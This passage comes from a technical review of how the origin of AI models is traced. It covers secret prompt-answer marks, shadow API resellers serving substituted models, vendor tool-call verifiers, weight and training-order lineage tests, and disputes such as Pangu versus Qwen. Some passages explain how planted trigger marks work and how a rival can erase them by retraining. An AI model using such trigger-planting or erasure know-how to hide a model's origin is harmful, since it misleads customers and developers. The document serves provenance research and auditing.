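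Xiong and colleagues propose that a registration authority choose the secret key and prompts, so that the claimant can't select convenient evidence. They also point out that proving a mark in court can destroy it, because the other side learns a prompt and its answer and can train the model to stop giving that answer. Chain & Hash is especially vulnerable to this because each answer depends on all ten prompts, so checking even one in public reveals the whole set. A developer who expects more than one dispute should plant several separate sets.

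Marks can also show which of two related models came first, something weight comparison usually can't do. Suppose developer P releases a marked model, and company A fine-tunes it, adds its own mark and publishes the result. A third party then copies A's model. The copy may contain both marks, so both P and A can claim it. But A's model also contains P's mark, and P's model doesn't contain A's, which shows that P's model came first. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes in favour of whoever can show their mark in the earliest public version.

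This procedure would give the wrong answer if a thief marked and published a stolen model before its developer released it. The mark identifies whoever planted it, who may not have trained the model. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore expect courts to ask for other evidence, such as training data records, computing logs or electricity bills.

### Why a mark does not single out the original

A planted mark only helps if the developer adds it before releasing the model, because adding one later doesn't mark the copies people have already downloaded. Customers can't check for a mark themselves unless the developer shares the secret, and sharing it makes the mark easier to remove.

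A good mark also carries over to every derivative. If a provider advertises the original but serves a 4-bit copy, the mark will probably still be there, so a customer who finds it learns only that the model comes from the right family. Counting matches doesn't reliably separate the copy from the original either. In Sun and colleagues' tests of Chain & Hash, the unaltered models gave seven to nine secret answers out of ten, and the 4-bit copies gave six to nine. Copies with a fifth of their weights pruned gave nine or ten, more than the models they came from.

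PROSE marks spread even to models that contain none of the original's weights. Sun and colleagues trained a student on 1,000 of a marked model's answers, only 50 of them to mathematics problems. The student then used the secret sentence structures in 57 of 100 conclusions, above the threshold of 22. This spread helps a developer whose licence forbids distillation, but it means a PROSE mark can't show whether someone copied the weights or only trained on the answers.

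## Audits and disputes over real deployed copies

Researchers usually measure a method's error rates on models whose origin they already know. With a commercial service or a disputed release, the only people who know the origin may have a reason to hide it. Audits of such models have produced strong suspicions more often than firm answers. Disputes that ended clearly usually did so because a company supplied the missing facts.

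### An audit of resold models

OpenAI, Google and other developers of closed models don't sell access in every country, and many students can't afford their prices. Resellers fill the gap. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call a reseller a "shadow API" if it sells access with its own credentials, gets round the developer's regional limits and doesn't disclose how it reaches the model. (This is a different team from those behind IRIS and AttnDiff.)

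The researchers searched published papers for these services. Among 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that queried language models through an online service, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. By December 2025 they had found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

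The papers attribute their results to GPT-5 or Gemini, so the results are wrong if another model gave the answers. To find out how often this might happen, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. The team first used LLMmap, which compares a service's answers with the signatures of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one, but their distance from its signature was more than 1.25 times that of the developer's own service.

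| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Distant match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Distant match | Match | Match |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Distant match | Gemma-2-9B |
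| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

To measure the error rates, the team set up six endpoints of their own. Three served the advertised model, and the other three imitated substitutions in the table: GLM-4-9B labeled as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine models in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. The MMD equality test, which checks whether two services' answers come from the same distribution, had a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a false-negative rate of 18.7%.

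At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance doesn't explain the eleven mismatches. But the trial covered only three of the eight advertised models, on endpoints the researchers ran themselves. A reseller may add hidden instructions or change settings, which could raise the error rates.

The eleven mismatches vary in seriousness. Only four point to another developer's model. Four others point to a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a seller would seem to gain little from that. LLMmap sometimes confuses closely related models, so some of these could be errors. In the trial, LLMmap could tell the two Gemini models apart, which supports the two Gemini mismatches, but the trial didn't include GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

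The match between "GPT-5" and GLM-4-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, is also doubtful. The two endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 units from GLM's signature, whereas OpenAI's own GPT-5 was 13.1 units from the GPT-5 signature. The endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below OpenAI's service on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a 9-billion-parameter model should have fallen much further behind. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3.3% of the same problems. The endpoints may have run a model that wasn't in the reference set, or switched between several. The evidence that they weren't serving ordinary GPT-5 is better than the evidence that they were serving GLM. The equality test also rejected both endpoints on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

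The equality test found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons between a reseller and the official service, but it missed at least one large difference. Service A's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points below Google's on the AIME benchmark, yet the test found no significant difference between their AIME answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat a pass as proof that a service is genuine.

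### The right model with the wrong answers

All three endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that model, although service A's was one of the distant matches. But on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the three resellers averaged 37.0%, while Google's service scored 83.8%. On a test of legal reasoning, the resellers scored 40 to 43 percentage points below Google's service.

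One question describes a patient in active labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. In all three runs, Google's service gave the right answer, which was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three resellers chose the same wrong answer every time.

A service can therefore run the model it advertises and still be a poor substitute for the original. LLMmap identifies a model by its characteristic ways of answering a few special questions, and these can stay intact when a fault ruins the answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest the resellers may have been serving the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited to save money. They also mention incorrect settings, shortened prompts and hidden changes to the user's text as possible causes, but don't claim to know which was responsible.

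The three resellers' answers on MedQA matched Google's between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. This similarity suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or software. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source relay programs, mainly One API and its offshoot New API, which convert requests for different developers' models into one format. If the conversion dropped a setting, several services could unintentionally have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues say performance alone can't establish the cause.

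Conversely, a wrong model may do well on a particular test. Service H's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B. In the team's tests, the real Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on GPQA, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, but only 3.3% on AIME, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. A customer who checked the service only with GPQA would probably not notice the replacement.

Safety research is also affected. One of the attacks in the audit hides a harmful request by reversing its characters. Under this attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness through Google's service but only about 0.67 through the resellers. A study that used a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

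Zhang and colleagues found no sign that higher prices came with better service, and concluded that price is no guide to quality. But they tested only 24 endpoints at three companies, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the two. They also combined identification, the equality test, accuracy and the steadiness of response times into one rating. Only four of the 24 endpoints had no flags on any of these measures.

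The researchers use "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint that is sold as one model but whose fingerprint matches another. The term refers only to this mismatch, and they don't accuse the operators of intending to deceive. They also don't extend the endpoint results to the 14 services they didn't test, or to later months, since a reseller can change its supplier at any time.

### How Moonshot checks the companies that host its models

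An outside auditor has to infer what a reseller is running. The developer of an open model has an easier task because it can compare each host's copy with its own. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began doing this in 2025 after users complained that Kimi K2 was less reliable on some hosts.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to make another program do something, such as search the web. A coding agent may make hundreds of these calls in a single job, so small faults add up. The software sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service.

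The first measure is whether the host's model calls a tool when Moonshot's does. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 2,000 requests and the host does so on 1,900, with 1,500 in common. Precision is 1,500/1,900, or 79%, recall is 1,500/2,000, or 75%, and F1 is 77%. A perfect score isn't realistic because the model's answers are partly random, so Moonshot ran its own service several times, measured how closely the runs agreed, and set the limits a few points below that.

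The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. A call with a missing or misplaced field may fail even if calling the tool was the right decision.

Moonshot tested deployments of two versions of the model on 15 November 2025. The third-party deployments included commercial hosts and two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang.

| | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
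|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service compared with itself, average F1 | 84% | 76% |
| Lowest acceptable F1 | 80% | 73% |
| Third-party deployments tested | 14 | 13 |
| Deployments below the limit | Groq (69.5%), Nebius (50.6%) | NovitaAI (72.2%), Chutes (68.1%) |
| Correctly formatted calls, lowest to highest | 72–100% | 83–100% |

The two measures detect different faults. Every tool call from Groq was correctly formatted, but Groq's deployment too often differed from Moonshot's in when it made one. The same model on Together passed the F1 test, but 28% of its calls were malformed. A provider's results for one model also don't predict its results for another. All of DeepInfra's calls were valid with Kimi K2 0905, but only 87% were valid with Kimi K2 Thinking.

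Many of the malformed calls probably came from serving software rather than altered weights. With Kimi K2 0905, four commercial hosts produced valid calls 72% to 73% of the time, about the same as SGLang (73%) and vLLM (76%). Moonshot recommends software that blocks any token that would break the required format, which a host could add to fix malformed calls without changing the model.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people to use copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates newer than a particular update. A host that had downloaded the model before then could be running the genuine weights with an outdated template.

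Moonshot's service also includes software that corrects the identifiers attached to tool calls before the model sees them. The model can make mistakes if earlier identifiers in the conversation have the wrong form, so a host that ran the released files exactly as published could do worse than the official service. When a developer's service is the reference, the "original" includes the developer's software as well as its weights.

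A later version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out with Kimi K2.6. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company explains that many of the strange benchmark scores reported by users came from incorrect sampling settings. Its own service now enforces the right ones for models that reason before answering. Moonshot went on to find differences between its service and other hosts that were harder to explain, and chose six checks to expose particular faults:

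- a preliminary test of whether the host enforces the correct settings, which it must pass before the others begin;
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images;
- MMMU Pro, which tests whether the host prepares varied images correctly;
- AIME 2025, whose long answers can reveal damage from quantization or from errors in the model's working memory;
- the earlier tool-call test;
- SWE-Bench, a full test of programming as an agent, which Moonshot hasn't released because it depends on a special computing environment.

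The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Moonshot announced scores for its own service, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, and promised a public leaderboard for hosts.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and it chose both the tests and the limits. It has released the program and half of the tool-call requests, so a host or customer can repeat much of the test. A host can also tune its service to the published requests, so the unpublished half is a useful check.

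These tests measure how well a deployment works, not which weights it runs. A host can fail with the original weights because its template is bad, or pass with a good 4-bit copy. Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit of Llama endpoints had the same limitation. This hardly matters to a customer who only wants working tool calls, but someone who needs to know exactly which weights ran would need other evidence.

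### Qwen ancestry in NVIDIA's models

Investigators can also test lineage methods on commercial models whose makers have disclosed their ancestry. NVIDIA's Nemotron series suits this well because NVIDIA built some of the models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, used two separately developed methods to test whether they could still detect this history in August 2026.

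Cisco used the weight score from its Model Provenance Kit. VAIL's method instead compares behaviour. It feeds a model a fixed series of tokens and records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, which ordinary text answers don't include. It then approximates the model's behaviour with a simple linear function. The fingerprint consists of the sizes of that function's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the function stretches its input in certain directions.

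For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours, the most similar models in a catalogue. They used the 15 nearest of 184 models for Cisco's method and the 100 nearest of 1,159 for VAIL's. Enrichment is the Qwen share of these neighbours divided by the Qwen share of the catalogue, so a value of 1 means Qwen models are equally common in both.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco | Enrichment, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL | Enrichment, VAIL |
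|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documents. To test whether this could happen by chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. No shuffle produced an ordering as strong as the real one with Cisco's method, and one did with VAIL's, which gives p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002. These p-values are probably too low, because several Nemotron models are variants of one another and the test treats them as separate cases.

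For the Qwen-based models, the 95% confidence intervals for enrichment were 1.46 to 2.02 with Cisco's method and 1.53 to 2.24 with VAIL's, both clearly above 1, which would mean no enrichment. Enrichment was lower for all Nemotron models together, at 1.46 (1.15 to 1.76) with VAIL's method and 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56) with Cisco's, whose interval just includes 1. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, served as a comparison. By VAIL's measure, Google's models had exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours and Meta's had far fewer than expected.

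This agreement is good evidence that traces of ancestry survive further training and release under another company's name. But a single model's neighbours aren't enough to determine its ancestry. With Cisco's method, the models based on Qwen and those based on NVIDIA's own weights all had between one and five Qwen neighbours out of 15, so a Nemotron model with three could belong to either group.

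For the models built on NVIDIA's own weights, Cisco's method gave the expected number of Qwen neighbours, while VAIL's gave more. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. Chang and colleagues consider this explanation possible but can't separate it from differences between the two catalogues or from chance.

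They don't treat the results as proof of descent. Similar data, tokenizers, teachers or training goals can also make models resemble each other, and the researchers took the ancestry labels from NVIDIA's documents instead of determining them independently. The study also doesn't cover whether Alibaba can reach a customer's data. An organisation that runs a Qwen-based Nemotron model on its own machines may have no connection to Alibaba, so anyone applying a rule based only on a model's national origin could mistake shared weights for continuing control.

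### Disputes that an admission settled

NVIDIA had disclosed which weights it used, but Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools, at first did not disclose that Composer 2, a model it launched in March 2026, had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours of the launch by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed it. The traffic included a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The letters "rl" suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts.

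The identifier was a strong lead because Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name in a label that customers weren't meant to see. It was not proof, since whoever runs a service can call a model anything. The identifier was available only by accident. Fynn noted that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the link the same day and said that about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have named the base model from the start. Moonshot's public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and described Cursor's access to Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership".

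Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes how Cursor chose it by testing candidates on programming knowledge, prediction of Cursor's own code and tracking of a program's state. Cursor then trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, before the reinforcement learning. This meets Cisco's documentation standard for a provenance link. The dispute had been about disclosure, though VentureBeat also questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

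The Miqu-70B leak of 2024 ended similarly, when Mistral's head blamed a customer's employee. Mistral had little to gain from inventing a leak, so his statement is convincing evidence of where the file came from. Zhu and colleagues' weight comparison linked Miqu to Llama 2-70B, but it couldn't have shown that Mistral had trained the model further or that a customer had leaked it.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

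Unusual knowledge was part of the evidence in the case of Llama3-V, a 2024 project. Bin Adil and Aamir describe it as substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an earlier model that also handled images. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain that investigators asked for the modern characters corresponding to rare inscriptions in oracle bone script, an ancient form of Chinese writing.

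The test worked much like a planted mark. Few models would learn to read such inscriptions by accident, so a suspect that can read them may have inherited the skill from the model that was trained on them. This evidence is stronger when the training material is rarer, because two models trained on the same inscriptions could both answer correctly without sharing weights. Zhang and Goldstein similarly object that the choice of questions can bias the result of any prompt-based test, and that outsiders may not know which questions would reveal the most.

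Comparing weights avoids this problem when both models are available. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Reflection-70B, which its promoters presented as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024. Volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found the claims didn't hold up. Bin Adil and Aamir note that in both cases the investigation depended on someone with the right skills choosing to spend time on it.

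### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Both sides in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE have stood by incompatible accounts. On 4 July 2025 a group called HonestAGI published an analysis in which it claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It accused Huawei of "upcycling" the smaller Qwen model, which means expanding its weights into Pangu's larger mixture-of-experts design and continuing to train it. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token.

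Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based their evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on the four attention matrices in each layer of a language model. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely the values are spread. Plotting this from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. After rescaling, they measured how closely two models' curves rise and fall together.

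The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba is known to have upcycled from a smaller model, still had curves that resembled its parent's.

Zhang and Goldstein have since tested the method independently on LeaFBench, the benchmark of 149 model versions, where it found 99.2% of derivatives at a false-positive rate of 1%. This makes it harder to dismiss the Pangu result by blaming a poor method. But LeaFBench includes many ordinary fine-tunes, which are easier to recognise than a model that someone has enlarged and trained on trillions more tokens.

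Correlations within the Qwen family also weaken the comparison. Yoon and colleagues report that these range from 0.4 to 0.9, and describe this spread as the natural variation to expect even among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If two models can score 0.9 without one being made from the other, 0.927 is less remarkable than it looks beside the range of 0.3 to 0.7. A dozen models are too few to show how often unrelated pairs score that high. The curves also reduce each matrix to a single number, discarding the arrangement of individual weights that makes Zhu and colleagues' test so powerful.

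Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It also said the model had important design innovations and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that some of its code followed standard open-source practice and that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code but weak evidence that it copied the weights, because a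 developer can train a model from scratch with another company's code.

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir say that newspapers in several countries covered the dispute while no neutral party could repeat the calculations. They also say that people argued for days over the figure of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models.

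Neither the correlation nor the denial settles whether Pangu came from Qwen. A test that compares individual weights and gives a p-value would be stronger than a comparison of curves. Zhang and Goldstein designed their method for such cases, including upcycled models and models with different tokenizers. Huawei could also answer the accusation by releasing weights saved throughout Pangu's training.

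## How continued change erodes the evidence of origin

In the Pangu dispute, the accusers say Huawei enlarged a Qwen model and then continued training it. If so, the later training made the copying harder to prove by overwriting part of what the model had inherited. Three other problems, which have different remedies, also make copies harder to trace: merging and distillation can give a copy several ancestors, other copies of the same original may look almost identical to it, and the original itself may change.

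### Evidence from the order of the training data

Some of the best measurements of how inherited evidence fades come from Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose test can tell a derivative from a model trained separately on similar data. The test works because a language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of old writing remain under the new. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, early experiments found no effect of training order, but later ones with better methods confirmed that there is one.

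The developer needs a record of the order in which the original saw its training text. The test then has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the training data and note each passage's position, t, in the training order.
2. Compute the probability of each passage under the suspect model and under a reference model that is known to be unrelated to the original.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation

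ρ = correlation of [log P_suspect(x) − log P_reference(x)] with t

where x is a passage. Any model finds a nursery rhyme easy to predict and a list of part numbers hard. Subtracting the reference model's value removes much of this variation, which would otherwise hide the faint effect of order. If the suspect descends from the original, later passages should be slightly more probable than earlier ones, so ρ should be above zero.

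The false-positive rate is exact because the developer shuffled the training data. Shuffling makes every order equally likely, and a model made without using the original can't depend on which order came up. Three passages have six orders, so an unrelated model would rank them in the right order one time in six. With thousands of passages, a standard formula gives the chance of any given correlation. The result doesn't depend on what the training data contained or on whether the suspect's maker used the same text.

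The test therefore distinguishes the two Pythia-1.4b models for which comparing answers gave misleading results. Pythia-1.4b-deduped has a p-value of 5 × 10⁻²³ against its own training order and 0.96 against that of its near-twin.

The guarantee holds only if the developer fixed the record in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could sort passages by the probability the suspect model assigns them and present the result as a training order. Publishing a digest of the order before release would prevent this.

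A small p-value shows that the suspect depends on the original's training run, but not how. Text that the original writes also carries faint traces of the order of the training data, so a student model trained on enough of that text might also produce a small p-value. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on fine-tuned and averaged models, but not on students.

### How many examples the test needs

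The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For an unrelated model and n passages, ρ × √n behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a value of about 5.61, which gives

n = 5.61² / ρ² ≈ 31.5 / ρ²

| Correlation | Passages for p = 10⁻⁸ | Tokens, at 64 per passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,150 | 0.2 million |
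| 0.03 | 35,000 | 2.2 million |
| 0.01 | 315,000 | 20 million |
| 0.001 | 31.5 million | 2 billion |

Halving the correlation quadruples the number of passages needed. With these numbers of passages, the developer has only an even chance of reaching 10⁻⁸, because the measured correlation will fall below the true one about half the time. For a 95% chance, the developer needs two-thirds more passages, or about 52.7/ρ².

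Small losses add up when people make copies of copies. If the original's correlation is 0.1 and each generation of retraining keeps 90% of it, the correlation falls to 0.035 after ten generations, and the test needs about 25,900 passages instead of 3,150. After 44 generations, the correlation is about 0.001.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the reference model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the unmodified Pythia-6.9b-deduped against its own training order, using 20 million tokens. The p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the model's near-twin Pythia-6.9b as the reference, 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 0.21 with no reference. Most developers don't train a near-twin of their model, so they would need far more queries than the best results suggest.

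### Fine-tunes detected and missed

With 100,000 passages, the test gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for 25 of 29 fine-tuned Pythia models. With one to five million passages per model, it gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 models based on the OLMo series, and below 10⁻¹³ for nine of them.

The four weaker results all came from the smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. One still had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The other three had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64 against the correct order, so the test effectively missed them.

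All three had become much worse at predicting the original's training text. Their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each token, was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. The probability given to a typical token fell from about 1 in 20 to between 1 in 90 and 1 in 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these makers escaped detection only by badly degrading the model. That is probably true of its general ability, but a copy fine-tuned for one narrow task may still do that task well enough to be useful to its maker, even with a high loss on general text.

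Evidence of origin survives fine-tuning better in larger models. Lambda Labs fine-tuned Pythia models of three sizes on the same instruction data, according to the labels. The p-value was 0.03 for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 2 × 10⁻¹² for the one with 6.9 billion and 6 × 10⁻³⁶ for the one with 12 billion.

### What remains after long training

Fine-tuning usually involves far less text than the original training. To see what much longer training does, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two finished OLMo models against the order of the data in their first training pass. After that pass, the developers had trained one model on a further 544 billion tokens and the other on a further 2.3 trillion.

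The first model still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but the test needed 64 million tokens of queries. The second gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens. If each passage had 64 tokens, as in most of the tests, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.006 and 0.002. Reaching 10⁻⁸ for the second model would take roughly 580 million tokens. The further training repeated the original's data in a new order, so these results don't show how quickly training on different text would erase the evidence.

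A developer who has the suspect's weights can easily run this many queries. On one data-centre graphics chip, a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 75 minutes to process a million passages of 64 tokens, so 256 million tokens would take about five hours. Testing a model behind an endpoint is harder. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens, sent as eight million short passages, would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. But this would take 56 million requests, which a provider would surely notice.

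If the endpoint returns only text, the developer can estimate each probability by checking whether the model continues the passage with the right token. This gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an unaltered OLMo model, using three million passages and one attempt at each. The evidence would be weaker for a heavily retrained copy.

Other evidence also suggests that models keep traces of old training data for a long time. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often models reproduce long stretches of training text word for word. In the one case of continued training it examined, the rate fell only modestly.

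The measured similarity between weights falls at a different rate for each method. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six derivatives using two methods that compare weights, PCS and ICS, and their own method, TrFP.

| Derivative | Further training, tokens | PCS | ICS | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
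| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The number of tokens used in further training is only a rough guide to how much the weights change. WizardMath had 360 times as much further training as the finance model, yet its weights stayed slightly closer to the original's. A PCS of 0.51 is still useful evidence, since unrelated models average 0.03. The exact weight test of Zhu and colleagues also detected Llemma.

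TrFP's steady 1.00 is useful for recognising derivatives, but it doesn't show how much a model has changed. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) addresses this with two measures. Trace identifies models with a shared base and stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after quantization, pruning, merging and distillation. Subspace Alignment fell after 4-bit quantization, heavier pruning and distillation, so it gives some indication of how severe the change was.

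### Evidence from text alone

A developer may have only text that a suspected copy wrote, such as the posts of a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of testing such text.

In one test, the software counts phrases of up to eight tokens that the text shares with each batch of the original's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. The researchers recorded the order of the first 100,000 training steps of Pythia-6.9b-deduped, then tested text from the model at step 100,000 and at later points in the same run. The table gives median p-values.

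| Further training, share of the first 100,000 steps | 6.4 million tokens of text | 19.2 million tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 43% | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Even with no further training, the phrase test needed millions of tokens. After 10% more training, 19.2 million tokens gave only weak evidence, and after 43% more, they gave none. The version that queries the model directly, using 40,000 passages, still gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ after the same model's training had doubled from 70,000 to 140,000 steps. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the phrase test could help estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from a model, but consider it useless for short posts.

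The other method works on much shorter texts. The developer takes a version of the original saved shortly before the end of training and repeats the rest of the training several times, shuffling the data each time. If the suspect text came from the original, it should be more probable under the original than under these reruns. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and two reruns, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though results varied widely.

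However, this evidence disappears quickly. In the small-model experiments, the test lost its power once the copier had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the original had trained on, even with 32,000 tokens of text. Repeating more of the original's training made the test more robust but took more computation.

### How far fine-tuning moves a fingerprint

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) shows, through controlled experiments, how an image generator's fingerprint moves as fine-tuning continues. (This team is not the one behind Prompt2Fingerprint.) The researchers used LoRA adapters to fine-tune two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL, each once on 1,200 photographs and once on 1,221 anime illustrations.

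Each version's fingerprint was computed from 400 pictures, generated from the same captions for every version. A program that distinguishes generated images from real ones converted each picture into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, after some rescaling, was the fingerprint. The fingerprints of SD1.5 and SDXL are 6.76 apart. The average distance is 2.78 between models from the same family and 6.06 between models from different families.

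| Model and training images | Distance from its base after 250 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 4,000 steps | Nearest base after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, anime | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.45 | SD1.5 |
| SD1.5, photographs | 1.99 | 1.92 | 2.15 | SD1.5 |
| SDXL, anime | 4.82 | 4.99 | 5.27 | SDXL |
| SDXL, photographs | 5.81 | 5.48 | 6.82 | SD2.1 |

Three of the four fine-tunes stayed closest to their true base. The fourth, SDXL trained on photographs, ended up slightly further from SDXL than SD1.5 is. Anyone using this fingerprint alone would mistake it for a new model.

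In three of the four runs, the fingerprint covered at least 85% of its final distance within the first 250 steps. After that, sixteen times as much training made little difference. These figures are a rough guide because each combination was run only once.

The fingerprint can also move without any training. When Chen and colleagues generated images from the same SDXL weights with different sampling settings, the fingerprint moved by 2.61, which is more than it moved for either version of SD1.5 over 4,000 steps of fine-tuning. Investigators therefore need to match the sampling settings before treating a distance between fingerprints as a sign of retraining.

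Results for published fine-tunes varied just as widely. The researchers grouped these models by their model card descriptions. Among "light" descendants, which included a distilled model and several merges, the fingerprint identified the correct base model for 551 of 576 sets of 16 images. Among fine-tunes trained towards a distinct style, such as anime or photorealism, it did so for 1 of 360 sets.

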